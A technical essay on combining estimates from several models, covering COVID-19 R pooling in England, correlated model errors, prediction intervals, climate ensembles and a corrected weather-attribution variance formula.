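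The official estimates of R for England used equal weights, REML and the Wald interval. Manley and colleagues report that the government's health agency required at least three models before publishing a combined value. EMRG, the official group that reviewed the estimates, notes in its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) that fewer models covered Wales and Northern Ireland. With three equally precise models that disagree strongly, a 90% Wald interval has coverage of only 76%, and the Knapp-Hartung interval would be 78% wider. With twelve such models, the Wald interval's coverage is 87%.

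Rounding hid most of these differences. The officials rounded the lower limit down and the upper limit up to one decimal place. All four intervals for region 10 then become 0.7 to 0.9, even though the inverse-variance interval is less than half as wide as the equal-weight Wald interval. Outward rounding adds about 0.05 to each end on average, roughly the half-width of region 10's Wald interval. The published ranges were therefore considerably more cautious than the calculated intervals. Rounding had this effect because one decimal place is coarse relative to the width of these intervals. For a forecast of 4,312 hospital admissions, rounding the limits to whole numbers would barely widen the interval.

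### The three simulations

The 2022 journal version adds three simulation studies, each with 12 models and 10,000 runs for every setting. The simulations use a true R(t) of about 0.8, the median combined estimate for one region in the first half of 2021, and draw standard errors from distributions fitted to each model's past submissions. Because the true past values of R(t) are unknown, the simulated errors in the estimates are based on the models' past differences from the estimates of REACT, a large home-testing survey in England. Those differences had a mean of −0.015 and a standard deviation of about 0.24.

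They recorded the coverage of the 90% interval, its average width and the average absolute error of the pooled estimate. All three studies used only Wald intervals. The authors judged, based on the comparison in the 12 regions, that Knapp-Hartung intervals would behave similarly with 12 models.

In the first study, the number of models with independent biases and skewed distributions ranged from none to all. Coverage stayed at 85% or more with both equal and inverse-variance weights, close to the theoretical 87% for twelve equally precise models that disagree strongly. Skew made little difference.

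However, the simulated models were more spread out than the real ones. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.24 would scatter the models by about 0.24. In the twelve real regions, the standard deviation of the estimates was between 0.06 and 0.17, and in region 10 it was 0.08. The real models were much closer to each other than to REACT. Part of the reason is that REACT has sampling error, which enters every model's measured error equally. Its dates and regions may also differ from the models'. But errors shared by the models would also put them closer to each other than to REACT, and the simulation leaves out shared errors because it draws each model's error independently. The simulated intervals were wide because the simulated models disagreed so much, so their good coverage is weak evidence that the narrower real intervals also have good coverage.

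**Correlated errors.** In the second study, every model had an error, and the authors varied how many models had correlated errors and how strong the correlation was. Performance worsened as more models had correlated errors. It worsened less with equal weights than with inverse-variance weights on all three measures, but the authors still describe the effect of correlation as strong.

The third study varied the correlation between the size of a model's error and its standard error. When the correlation was low, equal weights gave wider intervals with better coverage and less error in the pooled estimate. When it was high, inverse-variance weights did better on all three measures, because models with smaller standard errors then tended to have smaller errors.

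This third study gives the best practical argument for equal weights, because its authors could check which case applied. They plotted the width of each model's past intervals against its distance from REACT and found no clear overall relationship. Some models were more accurate when their intervals were narrower, and others were less accurate. Noise in REACT would partly hide a real relationship, so the check does not prove that the stated uncertainties were useless, but anyone who wants to weight by them would need to show that they are informative. A group that forecasts something observable, such as deaths, could make the same plot using the observed values instead of a proxy like REACT.

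### How robust the method is to correlated models

Bowman, a co-author of the study, later described the method as "pleasingly robust to correlated input models". She also wrote that up to a third of the models can be biased or skewed before its estimates start to go wrong, and that it still does well beyond that point if the models are not all wrong in the same way. Her claim about correlation is hard to reconcile with a simulation in which correlation strongly affected performance.

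The two statements are compatible if only a few models are correlated. Maishman and colleagues warn that the combined estimate deteriorates when more than three of the twelve models give the same wrong answer with high certainty, but they think it unlikely that so many would be strongly correlated. In a rough calculation for twelve equally precise models that disagree strongly, coverage of the 90% Wald interval falls from 87% to about 78% if three models have exactly the same error and the rest are independent. If six have the same error, coverage falls to about half.

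The authors do not report a measured correlation between the models, and there are reasons to doubt the limit of three. Manley and colleagues list 17 models or model versions that contributed to the official estimates at some point. Eight used data on cases or infections, five used hospital data and four used a mixture. Models can share a data source without sharing all their errors, but a change in who gets tested would affect many of the eight together. Some entries also shared code. One team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine ran the same program on cases, hospital admissions and deaths and submitted the three results separately, so the program could count three times under equal weights.

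Maishman and colleagues tested for dependence using a multilevel model that had one random effect for each model and another for the type of data it used. Its results differed from those of the ordinary equal-weight analysis by no more than 0.01. They concluded that shared data had very little effect.

That conclusion is too strong. With equal weights, the pooled estimate is the plain mean whatever the random effects are, so only the interval could change. There are too few types of data to estimate the variance between types reliably, and an estimate near zero would leave the interval unchanged. The test used only one date, and models fitted to different data may have happened to give similar estimates on that date. Like any comparison between models, the test also could not detect an error common to all of them.

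Manley and colleagues also tested robustness by recalculating the 2021 estimates with only the models that government teams ran. The two series were similar when the smaller pool had more than five models, but differed noticeably in July, when it had four models at one point and two at another. The similarity is useful to an agency that wants to spend less on modelling, but it doesn't show that either series is accurate, because both pools could share an error.

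### What a combined estimate can hide

Even a well-calibrated interval for the mean may be an interval for the wrong quantity. Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number*, applied one model to three sources of English data from March to August 2020: positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths. Because the model was the same each time, the differences between the results came from the data and from assumptions about reporting delays.

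Estimates of R differed greatly between data sources. In the North East and Yorkshire, R fell below 1 on 1 April according to hospital admissions and on 22 April according to positive tests. For about eleven weeks from late May, the estimate for England from positive tests was on average 14% higher than the estimate from deaths. Over the spring and summer, the share of positive tests from people under 50 rose from 24% to 77%. The virus was probably spreading faster among younger people, who rarely needed hospital care.

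Earlier, in the spring, R estimated from admissions rose to a local peak in every region, but R estimated from positive tests did not. Sherratt and colleagues link this to outbreaks in care homes, whose residents were less likely to get a community test but more likely to become severely ill. They argue that the gap between the estimates could have been an early warning, even without separate data on care homes. They therefore recommend showing the estimates side by side instead of pooling them.

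Their explanation is plausible but not proven. They interpreted the gaps with hindsight, and they assumed that the delay from symptoms to a positive test was the same as the delay from symptoms to hospital admission. An error in either delay would shift one curve relative to the other and create a temporary gap. They acknowledge this possibility and the lack of strong causal evidence.

A random-effects model treats this kind of gap as part of τ². If half the models track one group of people and half track another, the gap widens the interval somewhat, but the pooled mean does not describe either group.

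The official modelling group, SPI-M-O, sometimes recognised the problem. Its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020), dated 29 July, gives a combined R for England of 0.8 to 1.0. But it was not confident that R was below 1, because models using community test data gave higher values and the share of positive tests was rising. It also warned that R smooths over small or brief outbreaks, and advised caution with the estimates for eight of the eleven nations and English regions. The statement includes a partial check on pooling, for new infections rather than R. Four models combined gave a 90% interval of 1,000 to 3,000 new infections a day in England, while a national survey gave 4,200, with an interval of 2,200 to 8,100. The intervals overlap, but the survey's central estimate is well above the pooled interval.

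Manley and colleagues provide the clearest numerical example. They recalculated the combined R for two dates in 2021 using models grouped by the data they relied on:

| Models pooled | 90% interval, April | 90% interval, September |
|---|---|---|
| All models, equal weights | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.91 to 1.07 |
| Case data only | 0.81 to 0.90 | 0.98 to 1.15 |
| Hospital data only | 0.78 to 1.02 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
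| A mixture of data | 0.74 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.12 |
| All models, equal weight for each data type | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.86 to 1.04 |

The choice of models to pool made little difference in April. In September, the case-based models suggested the epidemic was probably growing, while the hospital-based models suggested it was shrinking. The centres of the two groups' intervals are 0.20 apart, about three standard errors if the groups are independent. The interval for all models includes the values between 0.93 and 0.98, which neither group's interval contains.

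Manley and colleagues emphasise that different weightings gave very similar combined values, and they take the September results as a reason to include models based on several kinds of data. That is sensible for the centre of the interval, but it doesn't correct the width. If the data types are the independent units, the analysis has three groups instead of a dozen or more models. A t interval from the three group centres in September runs from 0.78 to 1.12, twice as wide as the official interval. The same calculation for April gives 0.84 to 0.91, which is narrower than the official interval because the three centres happened to be close. Three groups are too few for a dependable interval, but the September result shows how much the official interval's width depended on treating models with the same data as independent.

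In the doctoral thesis *Collaborative outbreak modelling for decision support*, Sherratt (2024) develops the criticism further, arguing that combining estimates of R can interfere with detecting outbreaks and that the meta-analysis could not account for models fitted to the same inputs. Another concern is the generation time, the interval between one person's infection and the infections they cause. Many models need it to convert a growth rate into R. Sherratt cites a comparison of German estimates in which the choice of generation time was one of the two largest sources of disagreement.

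The effect of the generation time on R can be calculated from a formula that Manley and colleagues give for gamma-distributed generation times. If infections are falling by 3% a day, R is about 0.89 with a mean generation time of 3.6 days and a standard deviation of 3.1 days, the values that Sherratt and colleagues used in 2021. Doubling both values lowers R to about 0.79. The difference of 0.10 is almost twice the half-width of region 10's Wald interval. Some of this uncertainty appears in τ² if models assume different generation times, but if they all take the same wrong value from one published study, they share the error.

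Sherratt suggests standardising data sources and assumptions before combining models, so that the remaining differences are easier to interpret. This would make the estimates more comparable, but it would also reduce τ̂², because the models would no longer differ in those assumptions. An error in a shared assumption would then affect every estimate. A group that standardises the generation time should therefore repeat the pooling with other plausible values and add the resulting variation to the interval.

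A report can also show the pooled value alongside its components. Bowman's team plotted every model's estimate next to the combined one, with a colour for each modelling group, and officials discussed these plots every week. Colouring the estimates by data source as well would have made a split like the one in September 2021 easy to see. When the data-source groups differ by several standard errors, it is most useful to report the split, with a separate interval for each group.

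## Field use: climate models, prediction intervals and the outcome itself

The British pooling gave an interval for θ, the mean of all models like those in the pool. Most people who use a forecast want something else, either the true value of the quantity or the number that officials will eventually count. These need intervals of different widths. Write V for Var(θ̂), the variance of the pooled mean, and ω² for the chance variation in the outcome. With known variances and independent models, the difference between θ̂ and each possible target has this variance:

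| What the interval should contain | Variance of its difference from θ̂ |
|---|---|
| The mean of all models, θ | V |
| The underlying value of a new model | τ² + V |
| The true value, if the models scatter around it | V |
| The true value, if it is like one more model | τ² + V |
| The observed outcome | The variance for the true value, plus ω² |

V shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, but τ² and ω² stay the same however many models there are.

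### Two views of what the models sample

Climate statisticians have argued about the third and fourth rows of this table for years, because they have dozens of models but only one Earth. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* describes two common views. In the "truth plus error" view, each model's output is the true state of the climate plus an error unique to that model. If these errors average zero, θ is the truth, and a confidence interval for the mean is also an interval for the truth. In the "exchangeable" view, the truth is one more draw from the same population as the models, so it differs from θ by an amount with variance τ². Even infinitely many models would not show where in that population the truth lies.

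The gap between the two views widens as the pool grows. Suppose the models are equally precise and their within-model variance is negligible. If the truth is one more draw, the ordinary t interval for the mean contains it with probability

P(|t| < t*/√(k + 1))

where t has k − 1 degrees of freedom and t* is the usual multiplier. For a 95% interval this gives:

| Models (k) | Coverage of the truth, "truth plus error" | Coverage of the truth, "exchangeable" |
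|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 84% |
| 5 | 95% | 68% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 20 | 95% | 35% |

Errors that correlate at 0.5 between models would produce exactly the same figures, because under the exchangeable view half the variance of each model's error comes from the distance between θ and the truth, which all the models share.

The same paper points out that neither view is entirely satisfactory. The "truth plus error" view implies that adding models is enough to make a projection more precise. The exchangeable view leaves out the inherent differences between a computer model and a physical system, and both views leave out the errors that all climate models share.

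Sansom, Stephenson and colleagues (2013) advise against reporting a confidence interval for the plain mean of climate models' responses when those responses differ (*Simple uncertainty frameworks for selecting weighting schemes*). In their framework, such an interval would reflect only the internal variability of the simulated weather. A random-effects interval partly addresses this objection by including the between-model variance, τ², but it still leaves out any bias the models share.

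They do allow an interval when the models all simulate about the same response. With τ² = 0 the two views agree, since a further draw from the population would equal θ. Any shared bias also cancels out of an estimated change if the bias is the same in the past and future simulations, although nobody can check this without observations of the future. Sansom and colleagues found no dependence on the model in cyclone frequency changes over most of the North Atlantic, but with few models their significance test could miss real differences.

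Forecasters who later learn the outcomes can check which view fits better. If the truth is like one more model, it is as likely as any of the k models to be the highest or lowest value, so it lies outside their range with probability 2/(k + 1), or 18% for ten models. If ten models scatter independently around the truth, and each is equally likely to be too high or too low, all ten are on the same side only 0.2% of the time. A few dozen separate past forecasts would usually be enough to tell these apart. A truth that is often outside the range could also be a sign of shared error or of chance variation in the outcome. In all of these cases, the interval for the mean is too narrow to use as an interval for the outcome.

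### The prediction interval

The usual interval for the underlying value of a new model is

θ̂ ± t √(τ̂² + Var(θ̂))

Under the exchangeable view, the prediction interval is also an interval for the truth. Higgins and colleagues, who proposed the interval, used a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom to allow for two estimated parameters, θ and τ². Other statisticians use k − 1. The choice matters a great deal in a small pool. With three models, the 95% multiplier is 12.71 for k − 2 and 4.30 for k − 1, and with two models the k − 2 version does not exist. With ten models, the multipliers are 2.31 and 2.26.

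Using k − 1 degrees of freedom is right in one case, when the models are equally precise and τ² is much larger than σ². The expression under the square root is then close to S²(1 + 1/k), where S² is the sample variance of the forecasts. This is the ordinary formula for predicting one more draw from a normal sample, which uses k − 1 degrees of freedom. When σ² is not negligible, neither choice is exact, because τ̂² is S² − σ², or zero if that difference is negative.

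An analyst can also put the Knapp-Hartung variance, q Var(θ̂), into the formula. That corrects the uncertainty in the mean but leaves τ̂², usually the larger term, unchanged. The table gives the half-widths of 95% intervals for the two example pools. The last row uses a method from Noma and Schwarzer, described in the next part.

| Interval | Pool A (0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2) | Pool B (0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03) |
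|---|---|---|
| Knapp-Hartung interval for the mean | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Prediction interval, k − 2 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Prediction interval, k − 1 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Prediction interval, k − 1, Knapp-Hartung variance | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Prediction interval that allows for uncertainty in τ² | 0.63 | 0.10 |

In Pool A, the prediction interval is two to three times as wide as the interval for the mean. In Pool B, τ̂² is zero, so the formula assumes that a new model's value would equal the mean. The prediction interval is then a confidence interval, and with the Knapp-Hartung variance it is the same very narrow one as before.

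The conclusion often depends on whether the interval is for the mean effect or for the effect in a new study. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) cites a survey of Cochrane meta-analyses with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. In about 70% of them, the prediction interval included zero or effects in the opposite direction.

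### How often prediction intervals contain a new value

Partlett and Riley also tested prediction intervals in their simulations. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew one extra true effect and recorded whether the interval contained it. The table gives the percentage coverage of the usual 95% interval with REML and k − 2 degrees of freedom.

| Study sizes | τ² | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
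|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1σ² | 100 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
| Equal | σ² | 100 | 93 | 88 | 95 |
| Equal | 10σ² | 100 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| One ten times larger | 0.1σ² | 100 | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| One ten times larger | σ² | 100 | 87 | 88 | 95 |
| One ten times larger | 10σ² | 98 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Mixture of sizes | 0.1σ² | 100 | 95 | 91 | 99 |
| Mixture of sizes | σ² | 100 | 90 | 94 | 99 |
| Mixture of sizes | 10σ² | 94 | 92 | 95 | 96 |

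Coverage is good when heterogeneity is large and the studies are of similar size. Otherwise it can be too high or too low, and adding studies does not reliably improve it. With three studies, the multiplier is 12.71, which makes the interval so wide that its other faults don't show in the coverage. With ten, the multiplier does almost nothing to offset those faults, and coverage falls to 88% when τ² = σ².

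The Knapp-Hartung variance slightly lowered coverage, from 93% to 90% for five equally precise studies with τ² = σ². Partlett and Riley also tried k − 3 degrees of freedom, but this brought no consistent improvement. They advise caution with any of these prediction intervals.

The 88% is an average over two very different situations. For ten equally precise models with τ² = σ², the REML estimate of τ² is zero about 12% of the time. The half-width is then 2.31σ/√10 = 0.73σ, while the difference between a new model's value and θ̂ has a standard deviation of 1.10σ, so the interval contains the new value only 49% of the time. Kronthaler and Held found this split in simulations with an I² of 30% or 60%, where the coverage of individual prediction intervals often clustered near either 95% or 50%.

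Two newer methods deal with this by drawing many values of τ² instead of using a single estimate. They extend the procedures for the mean described earlier, which draw each τ² from a distribution based on Q and then draw a mean for it. The new methods then draw a new model's value from a normal distribution with that mean and variance τ². The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these values are the limits of the prediction interval.

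Kronthaler and Held tested their version of the prediction interval on sets of 3 to 50 studies, each with up to two large ones. Its coverage was typically close to 95% with more than three studies. The usual interval's coverage was too high with three studies and, at an I² of 30% or 60%, too low with 5 to 50. A simplified version of their method that fixed τ² at its estimate often had coverage below 80% with three studies, so most of the improvement comes from allowing for uncertainty in τ².

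Noma and Schwarzer simulated 4 to 20 studies of very unequal precision. The conventional intervals had coverage well below 95% when there were few studies, most clearly with five studies and a small or moderate τ². An earlier bootstrap by Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa generally had coverage close to 95%, and Noma and Schwarzer's method had equal or higher coverage. Noma and Schwarzer's intervals were usually a little wider, and with low heterogeneity their coverage was sometimes slightly above 95%.

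Kronthaler and Held re-analysed seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. They estimated τ² at 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2.13. The usual method gave about a 9% chance that a new trial's true effect would be zero or harmful, while their full method, which allows for this uncertainty in τ², gave 26%.

These methods do not help with Pool B, where nearly all the draws of τ² are zero, so the prediction interval is again little more than a confidence interval for the mean.

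### A weather-attribution interval that does not shrink

World Weather Attribution, a group of climate scientists, estimates how far climate change has altered the likelihood of particular heatwaves, storms and droughts. Otto, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution*, set out how the group combines observations with climate models. The main steps are:

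1. For each observational dataset and each climate model, fit a distribution of extremes that changes with global mean temperature.
2. Calculate the probability ratio, which is how many times more likely the event is in today's climate than in a cooler one. Take its logarithm, and find a 95% interval by refitting the distribution to resampled data.
3. Average the observational results with equal weights. All the datasets record the same weather, so the method does not divide their sampling uncertainty by the number of datasets.
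4. Pool the climate models with inverse-variance weights and a version of the Paule-Mandel estimate of τ².
5. Combine the observational and model results, again weighting by precision, and also calculate their unweighted average.

Step 4 is random-effects pooling, except for the variance. Otto and colleagues use

σ²_mod = Σwᵢ(σᵢ² + τ̂²) / Σwᵢ

Since wᵢ is 1/(σᵢ² + τ̂²), each of the k terms in the numerator equals 1, and the result is k/Σwᵢ, which is k times the usual variance of the pooled mean. When the models are equally precise, this equals σ² + τ̂², the variance of a single model's estimate, so the interval does not shrink as models are added. Haufs and colleagues illustrate this with three invented models that each give an estimate of 5 and an interval from 4 to 15, where the combined interval is no narrower than the separate ones.

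Their correction divides the standard deviation by √k, which makes the interval for ten models about a third as wide. They also correct step 5, where the original formula doubles the variance if the intervals are symmetric. The corrections change the pooled estimate as well, because step 5 weights the observations and the models by their variances. Without the division by √k, the variance for ten models is ten times too large, which gives the observations too much influence.

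Haufs and colleagues also propose a parameter-level method, which pools at an earlier stage. A fitted distribution has four parameters, which describe its location, spread, tail shape and trend with temperature. The method pools these parameters across models and then calculates the probability ratio. Its interval can come from a group bootstrap, which resamples the models, or a hybrid bootstrap, which also simulates new data from each resampled model.

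They tested all the methods in 1,000 simulated studies, each with two observational datasets and ten climate models. The true log probability ratio was 0.94, which means that warming had made the event about 2.6 times as likely. These are the coverage and average length of the 95% intervals:

| Method | Coverage, models only | Length | Coverage, models and observations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
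| Original | 99.9% | 2.44 | 100% | 3.09 |
| Corrected | 93.2% | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.75 |
| Parameter-level, group bootstrap | 89.8% | 0.61 | 87.9% | 0.64 |
| Parameter-level, hybrid bootstrap | 97.5% | 0.77 | 94.3% | 0.84 |

The original interval almost never misses, but it is three to four times as long as the corrected one. The corrected interval's coverage is slightly below 95%, which is unsurprising because a Wald interval has a theoretical coverage of 92% with ten equally precise models and a dominant τ². None of the compared methods uses the Knapp-Hartung adjustment. If q were 1, the adjustment's t quantile for ten models would widen the corrected interval for the climate models by about 15%.

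A t quantile would not fully correct the interval, because the estimates are also biased. In further simulations with up to 120 models, the corrected interval tended to have low coverage when there were many models with few runs each. Bias is a likely cause. With ten models, the pooled log ratio had a bias of about 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A hundred similar models would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.05 but leave the bias unchanged, at nearly two standard deviations. The parameter-level estimate's squared bias was less than a tenth as large.

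The probability ratio can also be infinite if a fitted distribution implies that the event was impossible in the cooler climate. In 39% of the simulated studies, the upper limit from the observations was infinite, so the original and corrected methods gave the observations no weight in the final result.

### Storm Boris

In September 2024, Storm Boris caused severe floods across Central Europe and at least 27 deaths. Haufs and colleagues applied each method to the storm's four-day rainfall, using two observational datasets and ten climate models. Converted from logarithms, the combined probability ratios are:

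| Method | Probability ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.5 to 9.4 |
| Corrected | 1.8 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Parameter-level, group bootstrap | 2.5 | 1.6 to 6.4 |
| Parameter-level, hybrid bootstrap | 2.5 | 1.3 to 11.5 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that warming had made no difference. Only the original method's interval includes 1, so an analyst using any of the other methods would report a significant effect of climate change. The observations could not show which conclusion was right, because every method's interval from the observations alone included 1.

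Part of the difference comes from the weights. The log ratio was 0.19 from the observations and 0.61 from the models. The original method's combined value of 0.40 is halfway between them, while the corrected value of 0.57 reflects a weight of about nine-tenths on the models. The significant result therefore depends heavily on whether the climate models' average is close to the truth.

### The case for the wider interval

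The simulated climate models in this test scatter around the true parameters, so the test assumes the "truth plus error" view. Haufs and colleagues list shared biases and dependence between climate models among the topics for future work. Otto and colleagues also assume that the models have no common bias, but they warn that the calculated uncertainty "may not represent the full model uncertainty", because biases shared by all the models do not show up in their spread.

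They give examples of such biases. Models of a European windstorm omitted changes in the roughness of the land surface, and their trend was incompatible with the observed decline in storminess. For a heatwave in Madagascar, both models and observations indicated that warming had made the event more likely, but their estimates of the increase differed by orders of magnitude. Models are known to underestimate trends in extreme heat. In cases like these, a narrower interval around the models' mean would still be centred on the wrong value.

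The wider interval also looks better under the exchangeable view. Suppose there are ten equally precise models, the variances are known, and the truth is one more draw from the population of models. The coverage of each 95% interval then depends on how much of a single estimate's variance comes from differences between models:

| Share of variance between models, τ²/(σ² + τ²) | Corrected interval | Original interval |
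|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 83% | 100% |
| 50% | 58% | 99% |
| 90% | 46% | 95% |

If climate models differ substantially and the real climate is no closer to their mean than a typical model is, the corrected interval misses the truth about half the time. The original interval's coverage is at least 95% in all four rows.

The factor of k is still a poor way to allow for such errors. Its effect is greatest when τ² is small, where the excess width comes almost entirely from natural variability that averages out across independent simulations. A prediction interval would have the right coverage in every row of the table. An analyst worried about a bias common to all the models can add a separate variance for it, as *On constraining projections* does with its discrepancy term. Readers can then see and dispute the size of the allowance.

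Multiplying the variance by the number of models also widens the interval enough to make false negatives more likely. Otto and colleagues weight the models by precision partly to avoid missing a real effect, since a false negative about climate change could create "dangerously false feelings of security". They already handle doubtful models another way, by reporting the unweighted average of the observational and model results and letting experts decide between the two. In a study of evaporation in Ethiopia, where both the observations and the models disagreed widely, they considered the unweighted result more reliable.

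### Intervals scored against what happened

Nobody can check an attribution interval against an outcome, because the probability ratio compares today's climate with one that no longer exists, and each climate produces only one sequence of weather. Forecasts of deaths or hospital admissions can be checked once the counts are known, but random-effects pooling of these forecasts has a different problem.

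A team that forecasts next month's deaths usually gives a range for the count itself, so its stated variance includes the chance variation ω². Random-effects pooling treats the whole stated variance as error in the team's estimate and divides it by the number of teams. Suppose nine teams all correctly forecast an average of 400 weekly deaths, with a standard deviation of 60 due to chance alone. The pooled mean has a standard error of 60/√9 = 20, and the 95% Wald interval runs from 361 to 439. The actual count has a standard deviation of 60, so it falls inside the interval only 49% of the time. The Knapp-Hartung interval would have zero width because the nine forecasts are identical.

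Averaging the teams' probability distributions avoids this. With equal weights, the variance of the averaged distribution is

(1/k)Σσᵢ² + (1/k)Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The first term is the average stated variance and the second is the spread of the forecasts. Neither shrinks as the pool grows. In the example, the averaged distribution keeps its standard deviation of 60, and its 95% interval contains the count 95% of the time. The original attribution formula similarly averages the models' total variances instead of dividing them by k.

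Loo and colleagues projected weekly COVID-19 deaths by averaging trimmed distributions, and their 95% intervals captured the actual deaths close to 95% of the time. This is good evidence for averaging distributions when the target is a count, though weaker than the number of weeks suggests, because errors tend to persist from one week to the next. It is not direct evidence about REML or the Knapp-Hartung adjustment, because Loo and colleagues did not use random-effects pooling for the deaths themselves.
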